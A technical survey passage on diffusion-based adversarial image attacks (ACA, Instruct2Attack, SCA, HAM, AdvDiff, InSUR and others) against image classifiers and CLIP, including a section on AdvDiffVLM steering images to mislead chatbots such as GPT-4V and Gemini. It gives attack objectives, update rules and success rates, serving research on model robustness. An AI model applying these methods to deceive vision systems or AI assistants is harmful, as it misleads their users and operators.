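1. BLIP-2, a model that captions images, describes the photo. The caption becomes the prompt.
2. DDIM inversion with w = 1 produces a series of 50 progressively noisier latents, $z^*_1$ to $z^*_{50}$.
3. The attacker raises w to 7.5 and tunes the vector that represents the empty prompt until denoising retraces those latents.
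4. The attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the last and noisiest latent, runs all 50 denoising steps and decodes the result into an image.
5. The classifier's gradient on that image shows how to change δ. The attacker makes the change and then cuts every value of δ back to between −0.1 and 0.1.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat ten times.

The third step removes the artifacts. The attacker tunes a separate vector $\varnothing_t$ for each denoising step, with ten rounds of gradient descent on

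$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \big\|z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, C, \varnothing_t)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the current latent and $z_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is the sampler's next one. The name for this technique is null-text inversion. During the attack, the attacker leaves the caption and the tuned vectors alone, because the caption carries the photo's meaning and the vectors keep the reconstruction accurate. Only the noise changes.

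Running a photo through the first three steps without adding a perturbation provides a useful control. Ten ImageNet classifiers mislabeled an average of 6.8% of the original photos and 7.4% of these reconstructions, so redrawing the photo accounts for almost none of the errors ACA causes. In the lighting and pose attacks on CLIP, by contrast, random versions of the edits already greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy.

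Writing G for denoising and decoding together, ACA solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.1}\ L_{ce}\big(f(x'),y\big) - 0.1\cdot L_{mse}(x',x), \qquad x' = G(z_T+\delta).$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives to the true label y. The second is the mean squared difference from the original photo. With ∇ for the gradient of this objective, each round updates

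$$g_k = g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla}{\|\nabla\|_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{k-1}+0.04\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_k),\,-0.1,\,0.1\big).$$

The running sum g gives the search momentum, and Chen and colleagues found that this improves transfer to other models. A value of δ that moves in the same direction every round reaches its limit in the third round.

### Skipping the gradient of 50 steps

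The gradient in step 5 is hard to compute. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{50}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{49}}{\partial z_{50}},$$

and each factor after the first requires a backward pass through the whole denoising network. The computer would have to keep the intermediate results of all 50 passes in memory, and it runs out.

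Chen and colleagues replace the long product with a constant. Solving the earlier noise-mixing formula, $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, for $z_0$ gives

$$z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,z_t - \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\approx 14.58$$

at the noisiest step. The derivation treats ε as fixed. In the actual sampler, ε is the network's prediction, which depends on $z_t$, so the constant leaves out everything the network does.

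The value 14.58 doesn't affect the attack, because the update divides the gradient by its own size, which cancels any constant factor. In practice, the attacker takes the gradient at the finished latent and applies it, position by position, to the starting noise. This is crude, but it can work if a change at one position of the noise mostly affects the same part of the picture. ACA's success on its own surrogate shows that the direction is at least useful.

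### A limit on the latent is not a limit on the picture

The values of the noise latent roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so a limit of 0.1 lets each value move by up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. ACA is therefore bounded in latent space. It has no such bound in pixels, because each latent position influences a block of at least 8 by 8 pixels and 50 passes through the network can amplify a small change.

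*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, another latent attack. In the paper's example, three conventional attacks change each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255, an L-infinity distance of 0.063. DiffAttack changes pixel values by up to about 214 levels, a distance of 0.84, and the altered picture still looks natural. Its changes follow the shapes of things in the scene instead of forming fine-grained noise.

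The latent limit doesn't guarantee that the picture keeps its content either. The main object has changed in some of ACA's own examples, and Chen and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 may have captioned those photos poorly.

### How well ACA transferred in 2023

ACA's main claim was that its images fool models other than the one they were built on. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photos. With ViT-B, an ordinary vision transformer, as the surrogate, the results were:

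| Attack | Success on ViT-B itself (%) | Average success on nine other models (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 6.6 | – |
| ACA | 87.7 | 58.7 | 125 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 78.4 | 36.2 | 9 |
| Natural Color Fool | 81.0 | 35.4 | 10 |
| cAdv | 96.5 | 24.6 | 19 |
| tAdv | 93.5 | 24.5 | 5 |
| ColorFool | 83.1 | 23.7 | 12 |
| ReColorAdv | 97.7 | 15.7 | 4 |

These rates include photos that the models already mislabeled. The times are for an Nvidia A100 processor with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate. ACA's time is split about evenly between inversion and the attack, and sampling from the diffusion model takes up most of both.

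Three older attacks were better than ACA at fooling the model they were built on, and ReColorAdv fooled ViT-B almost every time but seldom fooled other models. ACA transferred better to other models, beating the next best attack by more than 22 points. Its success rate also varied less between targets, from 54.9% to 64.6%, compared with 19.1% to 55.9% for Natural Color Fool.

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the search space. An attack that moves among natural images should find weaknesses that many classifiers share, while an attack on colors or textures may exploit peculiarities of one model. They add that the diffusion model contains attention layers like those of a vision transformer. Another possible explanation is that the attack changes the object itself, so that every classifier gives a new label and each new label counts as a success. Later work helps distinguish these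 explanations.

### Instruct2Attack

*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker specify the edit. The attack uses InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a photo according to a written instruction. The model starts from random noise and receives the original photo as a second input at every step, so it needs no inversion.

With two inputs, there are two guidance terms. Writing x for the photo and ℓ for the instruction, the ordinary editor combines three noise predictions:

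$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing) + 1.5\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + 7.5\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x,\ell)-\epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)\big].$$

The first bracket pulls the result toward the photo, and the second pulls it toward the instruction. Instruct2Attack multiplies the first bracket by a grid of weights α and the second by a grid β, each with one weight for every value in the latent. The two grids have 8,192 weights in total, and the same weights apply at all 20 denoising steps. All the weights start at 1, which gives the ordinary edit. They must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can weaken the influence of the photo or the instruction at any position but can't raise it above normal.

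The attacker chooses the weights by maximizing

$$L_{ce}\big(f(x'),y\big) - 100\cdot\max\big(0,\ d(x',x)-0.3\big),$$

where d is the LPIPS distance between the edited and the original photo. The penalty is zero up to a distance of 0.3 and rises steeply beyond it. Each round moves every weight by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient. The search stops when the label is wrong and the distance is within the limit, or after 200 rounds. If the final image exceeds the limit, the program adjusts the two guidance strengths, 1.5 and 7.5, until the image complies.

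The LPIPS distance limit of 0.3 is loose, since the ordinary edits already averaged 0.29. With a limit of 0.1, the attack still cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, to 15.6%. With 0.3, accuracy was 2.0%. Removing the limit lowered it to 0.2%, but the pictures became worse and sometimes no longer followed the instruction.

Four of the instructions were the same for every photo: "make it at night", "make it in snow", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". The fifth was specific to the photo. BLIP-2 wrote a caption, and GPT-4 used the caption and the object's class to write an edit, having been given 50 examples and told not to change the object's category. For a panda, it suggested bamboo in the background. For a baby's crib, it suggested adding a teddy bear, but "teddy bear" is itself an ImageNet class, so a classifier that gives the edited photo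 that label is arguably correct.

On 5,000 ImageNet photos, averaged over the five instructions, Instruct2Attack cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.5% to 2.1% and Swin-L's, a large vision transformer, from 85.1% to 8.4%. A conventional attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 brought both to zero. Instruct2Attack's images didn't transfer especially well between ordinary classifiers, whose accuracy averaged 57.2% on them, compared with 54.7% on images from the much older warping attack stAdv. Its clearest advantage was against models trained to resist small pixel changes.

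It would be natural to assume that snow or darkness causes these errors, but an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the method, suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues ran the snow instruction on 500 photos with and without the learned weights:

| Version of the snow edit | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Swin-L accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary edit, no learned weights | 71.6 | 82.4 |
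| Learned weights on the instruction only | 30.4 | 54.2 |
| Learned weights on the photo only | 25.4 | 36.0 |
| Learned weights on both | 2.0 | 8.8 |

When the weights were not tuned, adding snow lowered accuracy by at most six points across six classifiers. The instruction determines what the edit looks like, but the tuned weights cause nearly all the errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers fail because snowy and nighttime scenes are less common in the training data. Their own ablation is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the same classifiers handled snowy scenes well without the tuning.

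### Putting CLIP in the loss

Both attacks need only a differentiable loss that rises as the true label becomes less likely. CLIP provides one. With its scaled cosines as the class scores, the cross-entropy becomes

$$L_{CLIP}(x',y) = -\log\frac{e^{100\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{100\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

The attacker runs the K prompts through the text encoder once and keeps the results. After that, the gradient passes only through the image encoder φ, the resizing of the picture to CLIP's input size and the diffusion model. With this loss, ACA and Instruct2Attack become

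$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.1} L_{CLIP}(x',y)-0.1\cdot L_{mse}(x',x) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\alpha,\beta\in[0,1]} L_{CLIP}(x',y)-100\cdot\max\big(0,\ d(x',x)-0.3\big).$$

ACA's shortcut carries over unchanged, since it concerns only the diffusion model. The gradient shows what the search does to the image vector. With $p_k$ for CLIP's current probability of class k,

$$\nabla L_{CLIP} = 100\left(\sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k)) - (1-p_y)\,\nabla\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y))\right).$$

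The search pushes the image vector away from the correct prompt and toward each wrong prompt in proportion to the probability CLIP already assigns it. The vector for a husky photo would probably move toward the prompts for other sled dogs before it moved toward "teapot".

The loss needs the factor of 100, which the relighting attack's published loss omits. In the earlier two-class example, the dog cosine falls from 0.27 to 0.24 while the cat cosine stays at 0.25. The loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31 with the factor but only by about 0.015 without it, even though the label changes either way. In Instruct2Attack's objective, exceeding the LPIPS limit by just 0.0002 would cancel that 0.015 increase.

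This version of the attack requires the list of prompts, which a white-box attacker has. An attacker who knows the CLIP model but not the class names could guess the names, or do without them by moving the image's vector toward that of another picture.

An attacker without access to CLIP has to rely on attacks that transfer from other models. In Xue and colleagues' test, diffusion-based attacks transferred to CLIP better than color attacks did. An attack that follows CLIP's own gradient should do even better, but the main experiments for ACA and Instruct2Attack don't include one.

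### Less drift and less time

Work after 2023 kept ACA's basic idea but addressed two of its weaknesses, which are that it changes a photo's content and takes two minutes per image. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows an example of the first weakness, using a photo of a woman sitting in a sled and a man standing beside it. The earlier kind of attack removed the woman from the picture.

SCA (Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack) uses a different inversion. For each step t, it adds fresh random noise to the original latent, which gives a set of noisy latents $z_1$ to $z_T$. It then works out the correction that the sampler would need to get from each one to the next:

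$$n_t = \frac{z_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the latent that the sampler predicts and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise that it would normally add. With these corrections in place of random noise, denoising leads back to the original latent with no null-text tuning. During the attack, the corrections stay fixed and only $z_T$ changes, so every step keeps pulling the picture toward the original. SCA also uses longer captions from a multimodal chatbot, LLaVA-NeXT, and a faster sampler that needs only 10 to 20 steps.

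Pan and colleagues also replaced ACA's constant with an estimated gradient. To estimate it, they move the noise latent slightly in several random directions, run the sampler each time, and measure how the output changes. In their shorter sampler, 59.6% of the images made with the constant fooled the surrogate, ViT-B, and about 23% fooled four other models on average. The estimated gradient raised these rates to 89.0% and about 57%. The constant had worked much better in ACA's 50-step sampler, and Pan and colleagues point out that fewer steps magnify its error.

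SCA's images stayed much closer to the originals than ACA's, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.136 against 0.597, and each took 9.85 seconds to make instead of 125. The two attacks succeeded about equally often. With ViT-B as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues report average success rates of 61.8% for SCA and 58.7% for ACA, but only SCA's average includes the surrogate itself. Over the same nine models, both average 58.7%. For each of the other three surrogates, the two averages are also within a percentage point of each other.

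SCA changes the picture far less than ACA, as measured by LPIPS, but transfers equally well. This suggests that ACA's transfer doesn't come mainly from replacing the object, and it supports Chen and colleagues' explanation that edits made through a diffusion model exploit weaknesses common to many classifiers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LPIPS doesn't measure whether the object is still there.

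Pan and colleagues also used CLIP, but only to measure how similar the altered photo was to the original. The cosine between CLIP's image vectors for the two photos averaged 0.890 for SCA and 0.744 for ACA, or angles of about 27 and 42 degrees. These are large movements, since a change of less than two degrees relative to one prompt can be enough to change a label. The angles don't show how often the label changed, because that depends on which prompt the vector ends up closest to. This measure also wouldn't work for an attack on CLIP itself, because the attack would lower the similarity even if a person saw the same object.

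DiffAttack instead keeps the photo's layout by running the inversion for only some of the steps, so the latent it alters still contains much of the picture. Another term in the attack keeps the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which reflect the scene's structure, close to the original. The model's cross-attention maps show which parts of the image it connects with each word of the caption, and the attack spreads that attention away from the object. This treats the diffusion model as a second classifier to fool. Altering the prompt's vector instead of the latent produced images that transferred poorly.

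These attacks all change one latent and then let the denoising run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, argue that errors from such a single push build up over the remaining steps. Their attack, HAM, inverts the photo for 12 steps out of 30 and then makes a small change at every step on the way back:

1. It simulates the remaining steps to see what picture the current latent would produce, and computes the classifier's gradient on that picture.
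2. It removes the part of the gradient that lies along the predicted noise, because a push in that direction would interfere with the denoising.
3. It moves the latent along the remaining gradient, with smaller moves as the noise gets weaker.
4. It resets the mean and spread of each latent channel to those of the unaltered photo at the same step.
5. It denoises one step with no text prompt.

On ten ImageNet classifiers, Wang and colleagues compared HAM with ACA and DiffAttack. The success rates are averages over the nine models other than the surrogate:

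| Surrogate | ACA (%) | DiffAttack (%) | HAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 56.1 |
| Swin-B | 63.2 | 59.7 | 63.4 |

The classifiers mislabeled about 12% of the photos before any attack. HAM's success rates are similar to ACA's overall, though HAM does clearly better on one surrogate and clearly worse on another. Its images are much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of about 0.20 against more than 0.71 for ACA, and each takes 21.6 seconds to make instead of more than 200 on the same processor. Since 2023, attacks have therefore improved mainly in fidelity and speed. Their average transfer rate to ordinary classifiers has stayed at around 60%, though exact comparisons across papers are unreliable because the test models differ.

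### Using CLIP to reach a chatbot

Some diffusion attacks do follow CLIP's gradient, but to mislead a chatbot rather than to change CLIP's label. Many chatbots that accept images contain an image encoder from CLIP or a similar model. An attacker who can't see inside the chatbot can use public CLIP encoders as surrogates and hope that an image that misleads them also misleads the chatbot. These attacks don't use the class prompts, and their success depends on what the chatbot writes.

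AdvDiffVLM is an attack of this kind, from Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*. The attacker chooses a false description, such as a child doing a skateboard trick, and has Stable Diffusion draw it. The attack then adds a moderate amount of noise to the original photo and removes it again. At every denoising step, it shifts the result along the gradient

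$$\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\cos\big(\phi_i(x_t),\,\phi_i(x_{target})\big),$$

which moves the photo's vector toward that of the false picture. The four encoders $\phi_i$ come from different versions of CLIP. The weights $w_i$ change from step to step, so that an encoder whose similarity changes quickly doesn't dominate the others. The attack caps the gradient to keep the picture natural, and restores randomly chosen patches of the original as it goes, so that traces of the false picture don't collect in one place. The whole process runs ten times, each time starting from the previous result.

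An attack counted as successful if the chatbot's description included the main object of the false picture. AdvDiffVLM succeeded 91.2% of the time against LLaVA and 66.7% against BLIP-2, two open models. On 100 images, it succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-4V, 17% against Google's Gemini, 26% against Microsoft's Copilot and 58% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot, using the versions available at the time. The strongest pixel-bounded attack in the comparison did nearly as well on these commercial systems, at 35%, 12%, 25% and 50% respectively. With only 100 images, most of those differences could be due to chance. AdvDiffVLM was faster, though, taking 139 seconds per image instead of 732.

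The result closest to an attack on CLIP comes from UniDiffuser, an open model that uses CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, one of the four surrogates. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on every image in this test, so it can move the encoder's vector far enough to change a caption. If the vector moved all the way to the false picture's vector, CLIP would give both pictures the same label. But Guo and colleagues report captions, not labels, so it is unclear how often a partial move would change the label. The pixel-bounded attacks also succeeded on 99% to 100% of images in the same test, so the diffusion model was not essential.

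Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, use similar methods as a defense for the people in the photos. Their concern is that someone could collect photos from social media and ask a chatbot to infer the owners' age, income or occupation. Their tool, CloakDiff, alters a photo before its owner posts it. They call the technique adversarial guided editing, and it combines three terms during denoising:

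- The first moves the photo's vector, from CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, toward that of an unrelated picture. This worked better than just moving it away from the original.
- The second changes the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, to break the link between parts of the image and words.
- The third keeps the self-attention maps close to the original, to preserve the layout.

A second network then hides the original photo inside the altered one, so that the owner can recover it later.

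The altered photos had about half the LPIPS distance of AdvDiffVLM's. When three chatbots tried to infer five personal attributes, their average score for correct inferences fell from 0.31 to 0.19. Protection was far from complete, and LLaVA's score for guessing a person's education, for example, fell only from 0.43 to 0.38. The other tests compared the captions that nine vision-language models wrote before and after the edit. Lu and colleagues used CLIP to steer the edit and judged the result by other models' text, as AdvDiffVLM did.

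## How are adversarial images generated without a starting photo?

An attacker can use an image generator to make a whole picture from random noise instead of editing a photo. The attacker can steer generation toward a wrong label while the prompt names the true class, search for prompts whose pictures a classifier tends to mislabel, or generate pictures in bulk and keep the ones the classifier gets wrong. Most experiments with steering and prompt search have targeted ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The main evidence on CLIP comes from ImageNet-D, a bulk collection on which one CLIP model is right only 22% of the time. CLIP errs far less often on ordinary generated pictures, and a larger CLIP model was right on about 95% of the pool from which ImageNet-D was selected.

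### Steering toward a wrong label

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) builds on classifier guidance, a standard technique for making a diffusion model draw a particular class. At each denoising step, a classifier's gradient nudges the image toward that class. AdvDiff gives the diffusion model the true class $y$, such as "mushroom", but uses the gradient of the classifier under attack to nudge the image toward a wrong class $y_a$.

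The size of the nudge follows from Bayes' theorem. At each step, the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve with mean μ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The attacker wants to draw from the same curve, but with more weight on images to which the classifier f gives the wrong label:

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, y_a) \propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\; p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}).$$

Close to μ, the logarithm of the second factor is roughly a straight line whose slope is the classifier's gradient. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2$ times the slope. The attacker can therefore take an ordinary step and add the shift:

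$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}),$$

where s sets the strength. The DDIM sampler adds no fresh noise, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and this shift would vanish. For that sampler, which they used on ImageNet, Dai and colleagues subtract $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the gradient from the predicted noise instead.

The nudges have little effect in the early steps, because the classifier can't recognize anything in a picture that is still mostly noise. AdvDiff therefore also changes the starting noise. After a complete run, it computes the classifier's gradient on the finished picture $x_0$ and adds it to the noise $x_T$ for the next run:

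$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0),$$

where a is another strength setting and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the noise at the noisiest step. This is much like ACA's shortcut, which also applies a gradient from the end of the process to its beginning. On ImageNet, the attack makes five such runs and keeps a picture that gets the target label.

AdvDiff's pictures fooled ResNet-50 99.8% of the time and took about nine seconds each to generate. They transferred poorly to most other classifiers, fooling ResNet-152 20.5% of the time, Inception-v3 14.9% and the vision transformer ViT-B 17.8%. A variant that pushes away from the true class, without aiming at a particular wrong one, raised these rates to 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0%, but made the pictures worse. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically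 from a reference set, so lower is better. The unattacked generator scored 12.3, the original attack 16.2 and the variant 22.8.

Steering can also produce images that count as successful attacks even though the classifier is right. If the attacker asks for a dog and steers toward "cat", the generator may draw a cat, which the classifier then correctly labels "cat". Dai and colleagues call this a flipped label. They asked 20 people to pick out flipped labels among handwritten digits, 50 from AdvDiff and 50 from the older kind of generator that Song and colleagues used. People flagged 10.2% of AdvDiff's digits and 42.5% of the others. There was no such study for ImageNet.

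### Pushing only when necessary

VENOM, the attack by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, uses the same nudges with Stable Diffusion and an ordinary text prompt, but tries to do less damage to the picture. It makes two changes. Each nudge is a running average of the current gradient g and earlier ones,

$$v_t = 0.5\,v_{t+1} + 0.5\,g_t,$$

which evens out sudden changes of direction. VENOM also turns the nudges off as soon as the classifier gives the target label, and turns them back on if later denoising steps undo the error. If two complete runs fail, the nudges stay on.

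The two changes together lowered the attack's FID, measured against pictures generated without an attack, from 36.1 to 14.5, and most of the improvement came from the switching. The success rate against ResNet-50 barely changed, going from 98.8% to 99.2%, so most of the damage to the pictures had come from nudges that weren't needed to fool the classifier.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also question the transfer rates of rival attacks. In their test, 50.9% of the pictures from SD-NAE, which alters the prompt's vector, fooled a vision transformer, compared with 35.0% of VENOM's. But nearly half of SD-NAE's pictures were invalid, because they were distorted or no longer showed the right object. Any classifier will mislabel such a picture, so it counts as a successful transfer. They conclude that unless people first remove the invalid pictures, only the success rate against the attacked model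 is reliable.

Even the white-box rate may overstate the attack's success, because ResNet-50 also mislabels many of Stable Diffusion's unattacked pictures. The results also depend heavily on the setup. In AdvDiff's original test, 14.9% of its pictures fooled Inception-v3. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AdvDiff on Stable Diffusion, the rate was 60.7%, and many of the pictures were badly distorted.

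### Steering by named attributes

*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks like AdvDiff mostly alter fine detail and leave small, meaningless marks. This happens because a diffusion model works from coarse to fine, and the classifier can't classify the early, noisy images. SemDiff instead gives the classifier the sampler's estimate of the finished picture, which is clear enough to use much earlier.

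The attack also limits its changes to a list of named attributes. For ImageNet, these are sunny, rainy and foggy weather and three kinds of blur. A small network for each attribute learns how to alter the deepest layer of the denoising network so that the attribute appears. CLIP helps to train it. With φ and ψ again for its image and text encoders, the training loss includes

$$1-\cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{edit}})-\phi(x),\ \psi(t_{\text{edit}})-\psi(t)\big),$$

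where t might be "photo" and $t_{\text{edit}}$ "photo of a foggy day". The loss is smallest when the edit moves the image's vector in the same direction as the change of words moves the text's vector.

The attacker then adjusts a weight $w_{it}$ for each attribute i at each early step t. The weights minimize

$$L_{ce}(f(\hat x), y_a) + \lambda_1 L_{ce}(g(\hat x), y) + \lambda_2\sum_{i}|w_{it}|,$$

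where $\hat x$ is the estimated picture. The first term rewards the wrong label from the target classifier f. The second keeps the true label on another classifier, g, to discourage flipped labels, and the third favors small changes to many attributes over a large change to one. On ImageNet, SemDiff fooled ResNet-50 with 98.5% of its pictures and a vision transformer with 97.4%. AdvDiff did slightly better, at 99.1% and 98.3%, but SemDiff's pictures were closer to real photos, with FIDs of 29.6 and 28.1 against 33.6 and 35.3.

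The names of the attributes can be misleading. The networks that produce them are also rewarded for causing the wrong label, so the "fog" they learn may include a pattern that misleads the classifier. In another test, Dai, Liu and colleagues generated dogs that classifiers labelled as cats, but the attributes included a cat's fur, short snout and pointed ears, so it is doubtful whether labelling a dog with all three as a cat is a mistake.

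### Previewing the finished picture

Computing the classifier's exact gradient through all the remaining denoising steps is slow, and it can exploit weaknesses in the generator so that the generator stops following the prompt. Approximate gradients are faster to compute, but their direction can change from one step to the next, so later steps may undo the changes made by earlier ones.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, propose a compromise. Their method, InSUR, makes a rough preview of the finished picture by covering the remaining distance in one to four large steps:

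$$\hat x_0(x_t) = f_{\Delta_1}\circ f_{\Delta_2}\circ\cdots\circ f_{\Delta_k}(x_t), \qquad \Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_k=t.$$

Here $f_\Delta$ is one denoising step of length Δ. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient through this short chain, adjusts $x_t$, takes one ordinary step and makes a new preview. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the average success rate was 43.3% without a preview, 54.7% with a one-step preview and 60.1% with up to four steps. The time per picture rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

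InSUR also weakens the prompt's influence near the edges of the picture, which lets the attack change the background more freely. This raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% when the limit on changes was tight, but made no difference when it was loose.

Generated images have no original for comparison, so Hu and colleagues also generate an unattacked version of each picture from the same partly denoised image and limit how much the two can differ. They count only the pictures whose unattacked version gets the correct label, so errors that would have happened anyway don't inflate the success rate.

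The other problem is that ImageNet's classes are narrow. An attack on a great white shark can succeed by getting the label "tiger shark", which is hardly a serious error. Hu and colleagues use WordNet, a database that sorts word meanings into categories, to set a harder task. A canoe, for example, must get a label outside the whole category of boats. They generated six pictures per class and tested them on six classifiers, with these results for ViT-B as the surrogate:

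| Attack | Success, ImageNet labels (%) | LPIPS distance from twin | Success, broad labels (%) | LPIPS distance from twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 30.3 | 0.390 | 2.2 | 0.026 |
| SD-NAE | 51.7 | 0.459 | 33.6 | 0.300 |
| VENOM | 40.6 | 0.021 | 40.3 | 0.040 |
| InSUR | 69.7 | 0.038 | 55.4 | 0.039 |

InSUR had the highest success rate on both tasks while staying close to the twin. AdvDiff's 2.2% probably understates what it can do, because the small distance in that test means it barely altered the pictures. SD-NAE's large distances fit Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' complaint that it often changes what the picture shows.

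Hu and colleagues also ran a small test on CLIP. They used CLIP RN50 as the surrogate and generated pictures of vehicles. Each model had to choose between "police car", "ambulance", "taxi" and "school bus", which for CLIP is zero-shot classification with four prompts. They gave the same pictures to two chatbots, LLaVA and Alibaba's Qwen. The success rates were:

| Model tested | Without preview (%) | With preview (%) |
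|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (surrogate) | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| CLIP RN101 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 11.1 | 27.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 10.5 | 47.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2 | 35.1 |

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can steer a generator to make images that fool CLIP almost every time, at least when the choices are four kinds of road vehicle. The images fooled other CLIP models less often, but still at a substantial rate. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of pictures out of 36 to 40, so a figure like 47.4% is uncertain by about 16 points either way. The preview improved the result on all eight models, which is better evidence that it helps than any single figure.

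The same method can generate 3D objects. ResNet-50's accuracy was 2.8% on views of the attacked objects, but only 21.5% on objects generated without an attack, so the attack did not cause most of the errors.

### Searching for words

Steering requires gradients from the classifier and control over the generator's internal steps, but commercial generators such as Midjourney accept only a prompt. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead search for prompts that produce misclassified images. They fill in a template for a chosen animal, with slots for number, color, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The weather, for example, can be sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid. Fixed phrases in the template specify that the animal faces forward and takes up the main part of the scene.

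The search is a genetic algorithm that treats each prompt as an individual and each word as a gene:

1. Fill in the template at random to make 20 prompts.
2. Generate pictures from each prompt and give the prompt a score.
3. Pick pairs of prompts, with better scores making selection more likely, and combine their words into new prompts.
4. Replace each word with another of the same type with a probability of 1%.
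5. Choose the survivors, again favoring high scores.
6. Take the worst prompt and remove two of its words from the vocabulary, so that the search needs fewer pictures.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for up to eight generations. The score of a prompt p is

$$\text{ASR}(p) + 0.1\cdot\cos\big(\phi(G(p)),\psi(t_y)\big),$$

where ASR is the share of its pictures that the classifier mislabels, G(p) is a generated picture and $t_y$ is a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". The second term uses CLIP to check that the animal is still there.

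That check is very weak. CLIP's cosine similarities rarely exceed 0.4, so the term adds at most about 0.04 to the score. With eight pictures per prompt, one more error adds 0.125. A prompt that hides the cat but produces just one more error will therefore outscore a prompt that shows the cat clearly. The fixed phrases in the template probably do more to keep the animal visible.

Zhu and colleagues tested the prompts on ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, with 160 Midjourney pictures for each of ten animals. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the classifier on a more balanced set of animal photos:

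| Prompts | Errors, ImageNet classifier (%) | Errors, fine-tuned classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("generate an image of dog") | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Template with random words | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Template with combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Template with the genetic search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

Random words already produce errors in about a third of the pictures, so unusual scenes are difficult for this classifier even without a search for the worst ones. The search more than doubles the error rate. Successful prompts often included words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching". Zhu and colleagues report that such conditions also cause errors in real photographs, and that the attack works with other generators, including DALL·E 3, and other classifiers.

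Because the search controls only the words, the pictures are ordinary output from the generator and can't contain a pattern tuned to the classifier's gradient. The errors must come from the scene or from the generator's usual flaws. Errors from prompts with the word "foggy" are therefore better evidence about fog than Instruct2Attack's results are about snow, since tuned weights caused most of Instruct2Attack's errors. InSUR uses gradients instead of a word list, and one of its successful pictures also added fog, around a castle.

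In these tests CLIP scored the pictures but wasn't the target, though a 2026 audit of CLIP models reuses prompt search.

### Collecting failures

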